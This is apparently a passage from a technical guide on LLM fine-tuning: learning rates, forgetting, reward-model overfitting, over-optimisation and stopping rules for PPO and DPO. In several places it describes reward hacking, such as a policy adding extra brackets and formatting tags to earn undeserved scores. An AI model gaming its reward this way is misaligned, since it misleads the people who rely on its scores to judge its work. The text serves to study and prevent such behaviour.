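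This result concerns training loss, and Rofin and colleagues say they can't advise on how to balance forgetting against performance on new examples. Two models with equal training loss may still differ in how well they answer, as the SFT stage of InstructGPT showed. A comparison at equal training loss is still stronger than one at equal steps, where the run with the lower learning rate would forget less simply because it had learned less.

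### The base model's own learning rate

A learning rate that is safe for one model can be too high for another of the same size, and the simple model suggests that differences in curvature are the reason. If $\eta c$ exceeds 2, the factor $1-\eta c$ falls below −1, so each step overshoots the optimum and ends farther from it than it started. Training at rate $\eta$ therefore can't settle where the curvature is above $2/\eta$. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which lets the model settle in regions of higher curvature, where a fine-tuning step of a given length does more damage.

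Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness by adding random noise to a model's weights and measuring how much its predictions changed. In SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B, this sensitivity stayed flat while the pretraining learning rate was constant and rose steeply when the rate began to fall. When they fine-tuned successive SmolLM3 checkpoints, forgetting jumped at the same point in pretraining.

They offer this as an explanation of the catastrophic overtraining that Springer and colleagues reported in 2025, in which longer pretraining improves a model but leaves it worse after fine-tuning. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Results from Marek and colleagues add some support, since models pretrained at a high learning rate forgot less than others with the same pretraining loss.

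Marek and colleagues also propose a different cause, which is that a small model trained on a lot of text may have no capacity left. They pretrained one model on 20 tokens per parameter and another of the same size on 17,000. With a penalty for changing its predictions on earlier text, the lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, while the heavily trained model could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English.

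Both causes could operate together. Capacity alone doesn't easily explain SmolLM3's forgetting, which jumped while the amount of text the model had been trained on grew steadily. Whichever cause matters more, a learning rate published for one base model is only a starting point for another, and a small model with very long pretraining calls for extra caution.

### Replay and higher rates

Marek and colleagues found that replay, or continuing to train on text like that of the earlier stage, removes much of the need for a low learning rate. They trained on English and Spanish sequences in the same batch, using the ordinary next-token loss for both. The model could then learn Spanish at a high rate without the forgetting that this rate otherwise caused, and it reached the target much sooner.

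Replay doesn't require the original training text, because a language model can generate replay text itself. In a tiny model that learned four arithmetic and sorting tasks in turn, self-generated text eliminated forgetting. Marek and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. To get replay text, they prompted the model with only the start-of-document marker, and it wrote passages resembling its pretraining data.

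The choice of loss mattered more in this experiment. Penalising KL divergence from the original model almost eliminated forgetting, whether the penalty was computed on self-generated text or on pretraining data from another model family, OLMo. But training with the next-token loss on the OLMo data caused more forgetting than fine-tuning without replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that the next-token loss forced the model to learn an unfamiliar distribution, whereas the KL penalty only discouraged changes in its predictions. This penalty applied to general text, unlike the usual KL penalty in preference fine-tuning.

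These replay results all come from supervised training, but InstructGPT provides a little evidence from preference training. When OpenAI swept the learning rate for its 1.3-billion- and 6-billion-parameter models, every PPO run with a rate above $8.05\times10^{-6}$ and no pretraining mix diverged. With the pretraining mix, human ratings were less sensitive to the rate.

### The cost of a low rate

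Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, object that training at a fixed low rate sacrifices too much of the new skill. They trained models to answer questions about 200 invented authors, whose biographies no model could have seen in pretraining. Their low rate was the largest that kept average forgetting under 2 percentage points on validation benchmarks. They also tested a method that pulls the weights towards their starting values, and their own method, FINCH, which varies the rate with the loss. All these methods are forms of SFT.

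| Training | Qwen3-4B: new task | Qwen3-4B: change on older benchmarks | Llama-3-8B: new task | Llama-3-8B: change on older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 0 | 52.8% | 0 |
| Standard SFT | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| Fixed low rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| Pull towards starting weights | 83.5% | −5.4 | 82.8% | −6.4 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

The changes are averages over four benchmarks, in percentage points. The fixed low rate prevented most of the forgetting but preserved only 41% of the gain from standard SFT for Qwen and 55% for Llama.

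Different training budgets may explain why this result seems to contradict the experiments at equal loss. Prashant and colleagues allowed at most five epochs, or about 1,100 steps at the smaller of their two batch sizes. A run at a tenth of the usual learning rate would need about ten times as many steps to move the weights as far. Their result shows the effect of lowering the rate without changing the length of the run, which many people do.

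A fixed dataset also limits the training budget, because extra steps mean extra passes over the same examples, and 50 epochs on a few thousand examples can lead to memorisation. InstructGPT's reward model was not very sensitive to learning-rate changes of up to 50%, but it quickly overfitted when trained for several epochs. More steps and a higher rate are interchangeable in the simple model, but that model has no finite dataset to memorise. Memorisation limits how far a low rate can help DPO, which trains on a fixed set of pairs. PPO generates fresh responses, so it can run longer before repetition becomes a problem, though it still reuses its prompts.

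FINCH tries to avoid the choice between slow learning and forgetting. It sets the rate for step $i$ to

$$\eta_i=\min\!\left(\frac{\eta_{\mathrm{base}}}{\sqrt{\bar L_i+\varepsilon}},\;\eta_{\max}\right)$$

where $\bar L_i$ is a running average of the training loss, $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $\eta_{\max}$ is a cap. Steps are small while the loss is high, usually at the start. If the loss falls from 4 to 1, the rate doubles. Prashant and colleagues derive the rule from a proof that forgetting in one small step can't exceed a constant times $\eta_i\sqrt{L_i}$, where $L_i$ is the loss on the current batch. This is only an upper bound, and the proof assumes plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used a version of Adam. The empirical case is stronger. Over three tasks and two models, the average losses on older benchmarks summed to 61.9 points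 with standard SFT and 3.9 with FINCH.

Shrinking the gradients did not substitute for lowering the learning rate. Many developers clip the gradient, scaling it down whenever its overall size exceeds a limit. When Prashant and colleagues cut that limit a hundredfold on Qwen, the average drop in scores on older benchmarks only shrank from 9.6 to 8.3 points. The Adam optimizer is a likely reason, because it takes steps of about the learning rate even when gradients are small.

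FINCH may not carry over to preference fine-tuning. The DPO loss starts at $\log 2$, about 0.69, because the model and its reference start out identical. If the loss fell to 0.2, FINCH would nearly double the learning rate just as the model was fitting its pairs most closely and was most at risk of memorising them. A falling loss in SFT on new facts means the model is nearing its target, but in preference fine-tuning it can also mean over-optimisation.

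### Published rates

Reported rates for preference fine-tuning are mostly lower than those for SFT:

| Recipe | Stage | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 1.3B and 6B | SFT | $9.65\times10^{-6}$ |
| InstructGPT, 175B | SFT | $5.03\times10^{-6}$ |
| InstructGPT, 1.3B and 6B | PPO | $2.55\times10^{-6}$ to $2.55\times10^{-5}$ tested |
| InstructGPT, 175B | PPO | $2.55\times10^{-6}$ and $3.74\times10^{-6}$ tested |
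| Original DPO experiments | DPO | $1\times10^{-6}$ |
| Tülu 3, 8B | SFT | $5\times10^{-6}$ |
| Tülu 3, 8B | DPO | $5\times10^{-7}$ |
| Tülu 3, 8B | PPO on checkable answers | $3\times10^{-7}$ |
| Tülu 3, 70B | SFT | $2\times10^{-6}$ |
| Tülu 3, 70B | DPO | $2\times10^{-7}$ |

The table gives the peak rate where the rate changes during training. In Tülu 3 the rate drops tenfold from SFT to DPO, and the larger model uses lower rates at both stages. Each rate in the table worked in one setting, but these results don't isolate the effect of the rate. The original DPO experiments also used RMSprop, which, like Adam, scales updates by recent gradient sizes.

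How far training can move a weight depends on the number of steps as well as the learning rate. For the 175B InstructGPT, the PPO rates were between half and three-quarters of the SFT rate. SFT ran for 16 epochs in batches of eight, or about 26,000 steps. Its rate decayed along a cosine curve to a tenth of the peak, so the rates over the whole run sum to about 0.07. PPO took about 4,000 steps at a constant rate after a short warm-up, so its rates sum to between 0.010 and 0.015. Since Adam moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate at each step, SFT could have moved a weight five to seven times as far as PPO.

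Learning rates don't transfer between full fine-tuning and LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Zhang and colleagues used $10^{-4}$ for LoRA and $3\times10^{-6}$ for full fine-tuning of the same model.

### Running a sweep

Developers usually find the learning rate by trial, because the right value depends on the base model, the data and the length of the run. A sweep should space the rates geometrically, since the ratio between two rates matters more than the difference. For the SFT stage of InstructGPT, OpenAI tried seven rates on the smaller models and five on the largest. For DPO on a model of about 8 billion parameters, a reasonable first set would be $10^{-7}$, $3\times10^{-7}$, $10^{-6}$ and $3\times10^{-6}$.

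The data, the value of $\beta$, the batch size and the shape of the schedule should stay fixed during the sweep. Batch size matters because doubling it halves the number of steps in an epoch, which halves how far Adam can move the weights.

Comparing checkpoints of equal quality is more informative than comparing runs after equal numbers of steps, which makes high rates look best on preference gains and low rates look best on prior abilities. This requires saving checkpoints throughout each run and judging their quality by a measure outside the training signal. Among checkpoints of the same quality, the preferred learning rate is the one with the smallest losses on prior abilities, measured item by item.

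Testing low rates this way takes a lot of computation. Matching 1,000 steps at $10^{-6}$ takes about 3,300 steps at $3\times10^{-7}$ and 10,000 at $10^{-7}$, so the lowest rate would use about two-thirds of the computation in the four-run sweep. Starting in the middle and going lower only while each reduction preserves more ability at equal quality would take less. Once a threefold cut preserves nothing further, the sweep has reached the floor that Marek and colleagues found.

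The choice should also depend on how well the model keeps the abilities it had before fine-tuning. For the SFT models used to initialise PPO, OpenAI picked learning rates that gave low validation loss on both the demonstrations and the pretraining text. It chose the final PPO models by human ratings. Selecting by training reward would favour high learning rates, because they increase reward more in a given number of steps, whether or not the answers improve.

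If the learning rate is far too high, KL divergence usually jumps within the first hundred or so steps, the reward collapses or swings wildly, and sampled responses become repetitive or incoherent. A rate that is only moderately too high is harder to spot, because its reward curve looks better than those of runs with lower rates. When the runs are compared at matched quality, however, the one with the higher rate has a larger KL divergence and more newly wrong answers. In DPO, a steep early fall in the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses is another reason to try a lower rate, though it can have other causes.

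When the learning rate is too low, KL divergence stays close to zero, the DPO loss stays near 0.69, and quality is still improving when the run ends. A large $\beta$ can also keep KL divergence small. Extending the run helps distinguish the two causes. If quality keeps improving, the rate was too low or the run too short. If quality has levelled off, the penalty is probably keeping the model close to the reference model.

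A low learning rate can fail because of rounding. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring values in the 16-bit format fp16 are about $1.5\times10^{-5}$ apart. An update of $5\times10^{-7}$ is about 30 times smaller than that gap, so the computer rounds it away at every step and the weight never changes. In bfloat16, another common 16-bit format, the gaps are eight times wider. OpenAI avoided the problem in InstructGPT by keeping a 32-bit master copy of the weights, where small updates can accumulate.

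## When to stop training the reward model and the policy

For a given learning rate, the number of steps limits how far training can move the weights. With PPO, the developer chooses that number twice, first for the reward model and then for the policy, which is the model that writes the responses. If the reward model overfits, its loss on held-out comparisons rises. It is harder to tell when to stop training the policy, because its training score can keep improving long after its answers have started to get worse.

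### How long to train the reward model

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's reward model for a single epoch. Even one epoch was too many when they shuffled the comparisons, because the model could then train on the same response in eight separate updates, much as it would over eight epochs.

The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine are also partly redundant. If A ranks above B and B above C, A must rank above C. Nine responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a full ranking holds at most about 18.5 bits, roughly half what 36 independent yes-or-no judgments could hold. A model that has memorised a few responses can get many of the later pairs right without learning what makes a response good.

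Putting all of a prompt's pairs into one batch element stopped the overfitting, and validation accuracy and loss both improved greatly. The change also reduced computation, because the model scored each response only once. Ouyang and colleagues divided the loss by the number of pairs so that a ranking of nine responses would not count six times as much as a ranking of four.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) traces reward-model overfitting to responses that rarely appear in the data. In its example, response A has a true score of 1, while B and C have true scores of 0. The dataset compares A with B 1,000 times but A with C only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, C has a 27% chance of winning that one comparison. If C wins, the loss keeps falling as C's score rises further above A's, so no finite gap minimizes it. A reward model trained to convergence then ranks C far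 above A, and a policy trained on that reward model learns to produce C.

A single gradient step avoids the problem. Zhu and colleagues show that if all the scores start equal, one step changes each score in proportion to the response's wins minus its losses. A would have about 731 wins and 270 losses, a net of 461, while C would have a net of 1, so A would end up well ahead. This matches the quadratic model of early stopping, in which training fits such rare pairs late.

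This explanation simplifies a lot. One epoch contains many gradient steps, and training a neural network on one response also changes its scores for others, whereas in the example each response has its own score. Early stopping also has a drawback here, because a good response with few comparisons gets a low score too.

Zhu and colleagues instead propose moving every label part of the way towards the reward model's own prediction after each epoch. The model fits common comparisons before their labels change much, while the labels of rare comparisons drift towards even odds before the model has fitted them. In tests with reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters, ordinary training began to overfit after one or two epochs, but the held-out loss kept falling with the changing labels.

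Zhu and colleagues then trained a small policy with PPO against the best checkpoint from each method. With the ordinary reward model, true reward began to fall within a few thousand steps, even though the checkpoint had the lowest validation loss. Stopping reward model training at the right point therefore doesn't remove the need to stop policy training. They also note that their analysis covers random error in the preference data, and that systematic bias may contribute too.

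One epoch is a sensible default, but it isn't a universal limit. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained reward models for five epochs in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Those models had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the data contained only two responses per prompt, so each response appeared in only one pair.

Extra epochs may also make no difference. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained reward models on 2,000 comparisons for either one epoch or four. The validation loss was 0.686 after one epoch and 0.684 after four, barely better than the 0.693 from guessing, and the quality of the resulting answers did not change. One epoch on 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and gave substantially better answers. When a reward model is poor after one epoch, collecting more comparisons is likely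 to help more than training on the same ones again.

Validation loss is a better guide for a reward model than for an SFT model, because the reward model's actual task is to predict comparisons. A developer can measure it several times per epoch and keep the checkpoint with the lowest loss. The comparisons should be split by prompt, since otherwise the same response could appear in both training and validation pairs.

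### True quality rises and then falls

OpenAI ran PPO for a fixed length when training InstructGPT. Each policy trained on 256,000 of its own responses, about eight passes through the 31,000 prompts. A fixed length is convenient once someone has found a good one, but it doesn't show whether a new reward model is easier to exploit.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained policies to summarise Reddit posts using the same reward model but different KL penalties, so that some policies moved much further from the reference model than others. People then compared the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, people liked them less while the reward model predicted further gains, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with human preferences.

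Coste and colleagues describe this and similar reports as anecdotal evidence of over-optimisation. Tracing the whole curve for many reward models would take a huge number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human labellers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth.

Gao and colleagues labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one the gold model scored higher as preferred. They used 90% of the pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for validation. They then trained policies with PPO against each proxy, without a KL penalty, and scored the policies' responses with the gold model throughout. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

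Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons both reduced the decline in gold score, and a larger policy did not make it worse. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The design leaves out some real problems. The gold model's labels are consistent, whereas human labellers often disagree. The gold model also resembles the proxies, so they may share errors that human labellers would not make. Even perfect agreement with labellers would not help where their judgments differ from what people want. Coste and colleagues reproduced the general pattern with openly available models, so it does not depend on OpenAI's models or data.

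### Where the peak lies

Gao and colleagues found that one formula fitted the gold score well across reward-model sizes. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, then

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $R$ is the gain in true reward over the initial policy. The coefficient $a$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ sets how strongly over-optimisation counteracts it. In their experiments, $a$ stayed nearly constant across reward-model sizes, while $b$ shrank as the reward model grew. The formula is an empirical fit. It probably fails very close to $d=0$, where its slope is infinite. Researchers later fitted the same formula to DPO.

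At the peak, the slope is zero:

$$\frac{dR}{dd}=a-b\log d-b=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d_{\mathrm{peak}}=e^{a/b-1}$$

The gain at the peak is $b\,d_{\mathrm{peak}}$. It falls back to zero when $a=b\log d$, at $d=e^{a/b}$, which is $e$ times the distance at the peak.

If $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, the peak is at $d=e^{1.5}\approx4.5$, a KL divergence of about 20 nats, where the gain is about 1.8. By $d=e^{2.5}\approx12.2$, or about 148 nats, the policy is no better than when it started.

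The cost of missing the peak follows from the same formula. If $x$ is the distance divided by $d_{\mathrm{peak}}$, the policy keeps a share $x(1-\log x)$ of the best possible gain, whatever the values of $a$ and $b$:

| KL divergence, relative to the peak | KL divergence in the example (nats) | Share of the best gain |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 5 | 85% |
| Half | 10 | 95% |
| At the peak | 20 | 100% |
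| Double | 40 | 92% |
| Four times | 80 | 61% |
| 7.4 times | 148 | 0% |

The top of the curve is broad, so a developer doesn't need to find the exact peak. Stopping at half the peak's KL divergence gives up only 5% of the gain, and it probably reduces forgetting too. It also leaves a margin in case the peak comes earlier than estimated.

The margin is smaller when measured in training steps. Without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew in proportion to the steps. If quality peaks at step 1,000, the formula gives 85% of the gain at step 500, 61% at step 2,000 and none by about step 2,700.

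The peak's position is very sensitive to $b$. With $a=1$, it lies at about 7 nats if $b=0.5$ and at about 106 nats if $b=0.3$. A KL limit that worked with one reward model may therefore be far too loose for a weaker one. A limit also does not carry over between optimisation methods. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, both improved and over-optimised at much lower KL divergences than PPO.

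### A KL penalty or an early stop?

A KL penalty can hold the policy at a certain distance from the reference model. During training, KL divergence rises until the added penalty would cancel any further gain in reward, then levels off. Stopping early leaves the policy at a similar distance with less computation. To justify the extra computation, the penalty would have to produce a better model than early stopping does at the same distance.

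Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with several KL penalty weights and found that the true reward depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached. A policy held at 20 nats by a penalty would be about as good as an unpenalised one stopped at 20 nats. They describe the penalty's effect on true reward as "akin to early stopping".

The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given KL divergence. This is probably because it discourages changes that earn no proxy reward, so more of the divergence comes from changes that do, including those that exploit the reward model's errors. The training reward therefore overstates quality by more with a penalty than without one.

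Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They mostly used default settings for PPO, which limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version. This slows the growth of KL divergence from the initial policy. They could not explain why this slowing seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

Coste and colleagues tested penalties in a similar setup, using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and flipping 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among labellers. With a single reward model, a penalty weight of 0.2 eliminated over-optimisation but significantly reduced final performance. That fits the view of a penalty as a blunt limit on distance, though they compared policies after 3,000 PPO steps and did not compare the penalty with early stopping.

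A better reward signal allowed a much weaker penalty. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then used either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a term that grows with their disagreement. If one model overrates a response, the other four can limit the effect on the combined score. With either method, a penalty weight of 0.01 was enough to prevent over-optimisation without a notable loss of performance. Neither method can correct an error that all five models learned from the same data.

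Later work gives stronger reasons to doubt that only distance matters. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied reference resets, which replace the reference model with the current policy at regular intervals. The KL penalty then penalizes movement away from the latest copy instead of the original model.

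In theory, resets should be equivalent to a weaker penalty. One full round of optimisation multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, apart from rescaling. Resetting and optimising again multiplies it by the same factor, giving $\exp(2r/\beta)$, which a single round with weight $\beta/2$ would also produce. In practice, Ackermann and colleagues found that no fixed weight they tried matched resets on a 1-billion-parameter model trained to summarise Reddit posts. They used GRPO and judged quality with a separate, larger reward model. Resets raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. Resets also helped two of the three other models tested, and the third scored 82.0% with resets and 82.5% without.

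Ackermann and colleagues attribute the improvement to flatter solutions, where small changes to the weights barely change the reward. Reward models make many of their errors at sharp peaks, where a small change in the response raises the score far more than it should. After each reset, the gradient started large and shrank only after the reward had levelled off. As the gradient shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current responses. Stopping when the reward levelled off would have lost that benefit, so a plateau in training reward is a poor signal to stop, at least with this method.

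Another of their experiments bears more directly on the comparison with early stopping. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on general instructions and stopped every run early according to its win rate during training. They also tested gradient regularisation, which adds a charge for large gradients to steer the policy towards flatter solutions. The table gives win rates against reference responses, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge:

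| Training, with early stopping | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation, no KL penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty added between 4 and 9 percentage points here, whereas it should have added little if its only effect were to stop a run early. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Ackermann and colleagues tuned the strength of each form of regularisation, while the unpenalised runs had no such setting. They repeated only the 1.5B experiment with new SFT and reward models.

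The two results may also differ because of the algorithms. Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch, which removes the limit that PPO places on each round of updates. An explicit KL penalty may matter more when nothing else restrains the policy. On this evidence, planning to stop early isn't a good enough reason to drop the penalty. Neither early stopping nor a KL penalty replaces mixing in pretraining data for abilities that the preference prompts never exercise.

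### A stopping rule with a guarantee

The formula from Gao and colleagues can locate the peak only after someone has measured true quality. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule for stopping before true reward can fall. The rule works without measuring true reward, but it needs a limit on how wrong the proxy reward can be.

Karwowski and colleagues describe a policy by how often it takes each possible action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The policy's total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so a reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of frequencies. They measure the error in the proxy reward as the angle between its direction and the true reward's. The developer supplies an upper limit $\theta$ on this angle.

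Suppose that the next step of training makes an angle $\varphi$ with the proxy's direction. Its angle with the true direction is then at most $\varphi+\theta$. As long as that sum is no more than 90 degrees, the step can't reduce the true reward. The condition is equivalent to

$$\cos\varphi\ \ge\ \sin\theta$$

The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance, as a share of the maximum possible. Training stops when this share falls below $\sin\theta$. If $\theta$ is 30 degrees, training stops once the policy gains proxy reward at less than half the maximum rate.

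At first, the policy can move straight in the direction of the proxy reward. It then reaches constraints, such as the requirement that no action have a negative frequency, and has to turn. Each turn makes further proxy reward harder to gain and increases the risk that true reward will fall.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule, but never declined when the rule was used. But the rule stopped many runs that could safely have continued, and the average loss of reward ranged from 10% to 44%, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

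The method gives up a lot of true reward because it guards against a decline in any true reward within the permitted angle. Most of those rewards would still have increased if training had continued. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly when avoiding a decline is essential.

Using it on a language model would be difficult. There are far too many possible responses to list, so a developer would have to estimate the frequencies from samples, which is noisy and takes a lot of compute. The angle is also unknown, and if the developer sets the limit too low, the guarantee no longer holds. Expert judgments could help estimate the angle, but a developer who can afford enough of them could also use them to choose a checkpoint directly.

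### Choosing a stopping rule

A KL budget stops training when KL divergence reaches a set value. Checking it takes little compute and can be done at every step. One way to set the budget is to run a pilot past the point where quality starts to fall, judge several checkpoints, and fit $R=d(a-b\log d)$ to the results. Dividing by $d$ gives $R/d=a-b\log d$, so a plot of $R/d$ against $\log d$ should be a straight line with slope $-b$.

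Fitting only the early part of a run is risky. In the example with $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, the true gains are 1.52 at 5 nats and 1.71 at 10 nats, and fitting the curve to those two points correctly puts the peak at 20 nats. If noise lowers the measurement at 10 nats by 6%, to 1.61, the predicted peak drops to 11 nats. Using checkpoints on both sides of the peak gives a much safer estimate. The developer should repeat the pilot after changing the reward model.

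A held-out reward model, trained on separate comparisons and never used as a reward, can score thousands of responses from each policy checkpoint. If the average score falls over several checkpoints while the training reward keeps rising, the policy is probably exploiting errors specific to the training reward model. Using different comparisons to train the held-out model matters more than using a different random seed, because two models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share many errors. Even with separate data, both models may give higher scores to long answers if both groups of labellers preferred them.

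Held-out prompts alone are a weaker check. They can show whether the policy has memorised its training prompts, but if the same reward model scores the answers, an error in that model can raise the score on new prompts too. In *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta ran PPO for 200 to 400 iterations and used evaluations on held-out prompts to decide when to stop. To check that its reward scores were not diverging from human preferences, Meta also used a second reward model, trained on a range of public preference datasets, and reported no divergence.

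Judgments by people, or by a strong model that played no part in training, can reveal errors that both reward models share. Their main drawback is cost. When the win rate is near 50%, estimating it to within 3 percentage points at 95% confidence requires about 1,070 comparisons per checkpoint. Such precision is rarely necessary because quality changes slowly near its peak. It is enough to judge a few widely spaced checkpoints and choose the earliest whose quality is statistically close to the best. An earlier checkpoint usually has a lower KL divergence, so it has probably forgotten less.

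The results also need breaking down by type of prompt. In a mathematics experiment without regularisation, Ackermann and colleagues found that between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy rose by 0.9 points on the easiest questions but fell by 0.9 to 2.3 points in each of the four harder groups. These changes are small, but the reward was based on checkable answers, where a developer might not expect to need an early stop.

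A rise in gradient size may also be a warning sign. Ackermann and colleagues trained a small model on school mathematics, using another small language model to score its answers. Without regularisation, the policy learned to add extra brackets and formatting tags that earned undeserved high scores. Gradient size rose as the policy's true accuracy collapsed. Most training software already logs gradient size, but Ackermann and colleagues did not test it as a stopping rule by setting a threshold and counting false alarms. They also warn that it could mislead if a reward has errors over a broad, flat region. A sudden rise is a good reason to read some responses and evaluate the current checkpoint, but not enough to end a run automatically.

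A developer can track KL divergence and gradient size at every step and score each saved checkpoint with a held-out reward model, while people need to judge only a few checkpoints. Saving checkpoints matters more than stopping at exactly the right moment, because the developer can return to an earlier one once a decline is clear.

Stopping doesn't have to end preference fine-tuning. The developer can collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses, train a new reward model on them, and continue. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances $d$ add up. With $k$ equal rounds, the total gain becomes

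$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k)$$

In the example, a second round would double the distance at the peak and raise the gain there from about 1.8 to 3.6. KL divergence is the square of the distance, so it would quadruple to about 80 nats. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail once the rounds become too short. Even if it holds, the extra divergence could come with more forgetting, which a new reward model would not prevent.

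## When to stop training on fixed preference pairs

DPO trains directly on preference pairs collected beforehand, without a separate reward model whose training a developer could stop early. A single stopping point therefore has to limit both memorisation and over-optimisation. Stopping is still necessary despite the KL penalty in DPO's derivation, because on most preference datasets a model with enough capacity has no best trade-off for the chosen $\beta$ at which training would settle.

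### Why the KL penalty doesn't end the run

Let $h=g(y_w)-g(y_l)$ be the gap that training has opened between the chosen and rejected responses, in nats. The DPO loss on one pair is then $\log(1+e^{-\beta h})$. With $\beta=0.1$, what happens as the gap grows depends on whether the labels are unanimous:

| Gap (nats) | Loss if the response always wins | Average loss if it wins 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
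| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.413 |
| 22 | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 0.507 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 1.000 |

If a response wins a share $q$ of its comparisons, the loss is lowest at a gap of $\log\big(q/(1-q)\big)/\beta$. With $q = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this optimal gap is about 22 nats, and doubling $\beta$ would halve it. If the response always wins, the optimal gap is infinite whatever the value of $\beta$.

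Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, criticise DPO because when one of two responses always wins, the optimal model gives the other a probability of zero, however strong the KL penalty. They add that small samples make the problem worse. If people prefer a response 80% of the time, three judgments will all favour it about half the time. With only one judgment per pair, every pair appears to have a response that always wins.

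In practice, a network at first treats similar pairs alike, so conflicting labels among them act like repeated judgments of one pair and keep the gap finite. Each further pass over the data makes the network better at distinguishing individual pairs, and once it can distinguish them, it can widen all the gaps at the same time.

PPO partly avoids this problem because its reward model usually underfits. Unanimous labels would push the reward model's scores towards infinity too, but developers regularise it or stop its training long before that. The policy then optimises finite scores, so the KL penalty works as intended. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that DPO loses this protection by dropping the reward model, and mention early stopping as one way to limit the resulting overfitting.

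$\beta$ still matters in a run of limited length, because it controls how quickly a pair loses influence. A pair's weight in the gradient falls to a fifth of its starting value at a gap of 22 nats with $\beta=0.1$, and at 4.4 nats with $\beta=0.5$. Adam can partly offset this drop in weight, since it scales updates back up when all the gradients shrink together.

### IPO's fixed target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose changing the objective so that it has a finite optimum. DPO in effect maximises the log-odds of winning a comparison, which heavily rewards near-certainty. Raising a win probability from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, while going from 50% to 60% adds only 0.4. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) maximises the probability itself, so the same two improvements count for 0.9 and 10 percentage points.

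The resulting loss on a pair is

$$\left(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

where $\tau$ is the strength of the KL penalty, the role that $\beta$ plays in DPO. With $\tau=0.1$ the target gap is 5 nats. If the gap grows beyond that, the loss rises and the gradient pushes it back. Conflicting labels lower the target, so a response that wins 90% of the time should end up with a gap of 4 nats.

One test used three possible responses, no prompt, and preference data in which A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had converged on always choosing A at every penalty strength tested. IPO stayed closer to the reference model as the penalty grew. These results confirm the mathematics, but the model had only three adjustable numbers, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues left tests on language models to later work.

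IPO can't replace early stopping because it only limits the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. Both responses can still lose probability together, as they can under DPO.

### Over-optimisation within a single epoch

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and IPO on language models, along with SLiC, which uses a hinge loss. The three losses differ mainly in what happens after the gap reaches $1/\beta$:

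| Method | Loss on a pair | Once the gap passes $1/\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$ | Keeps falling |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\,1-\beta h)$ | Stays at zero |
| IPO | $(\beta h-1)^2$ | Rises |

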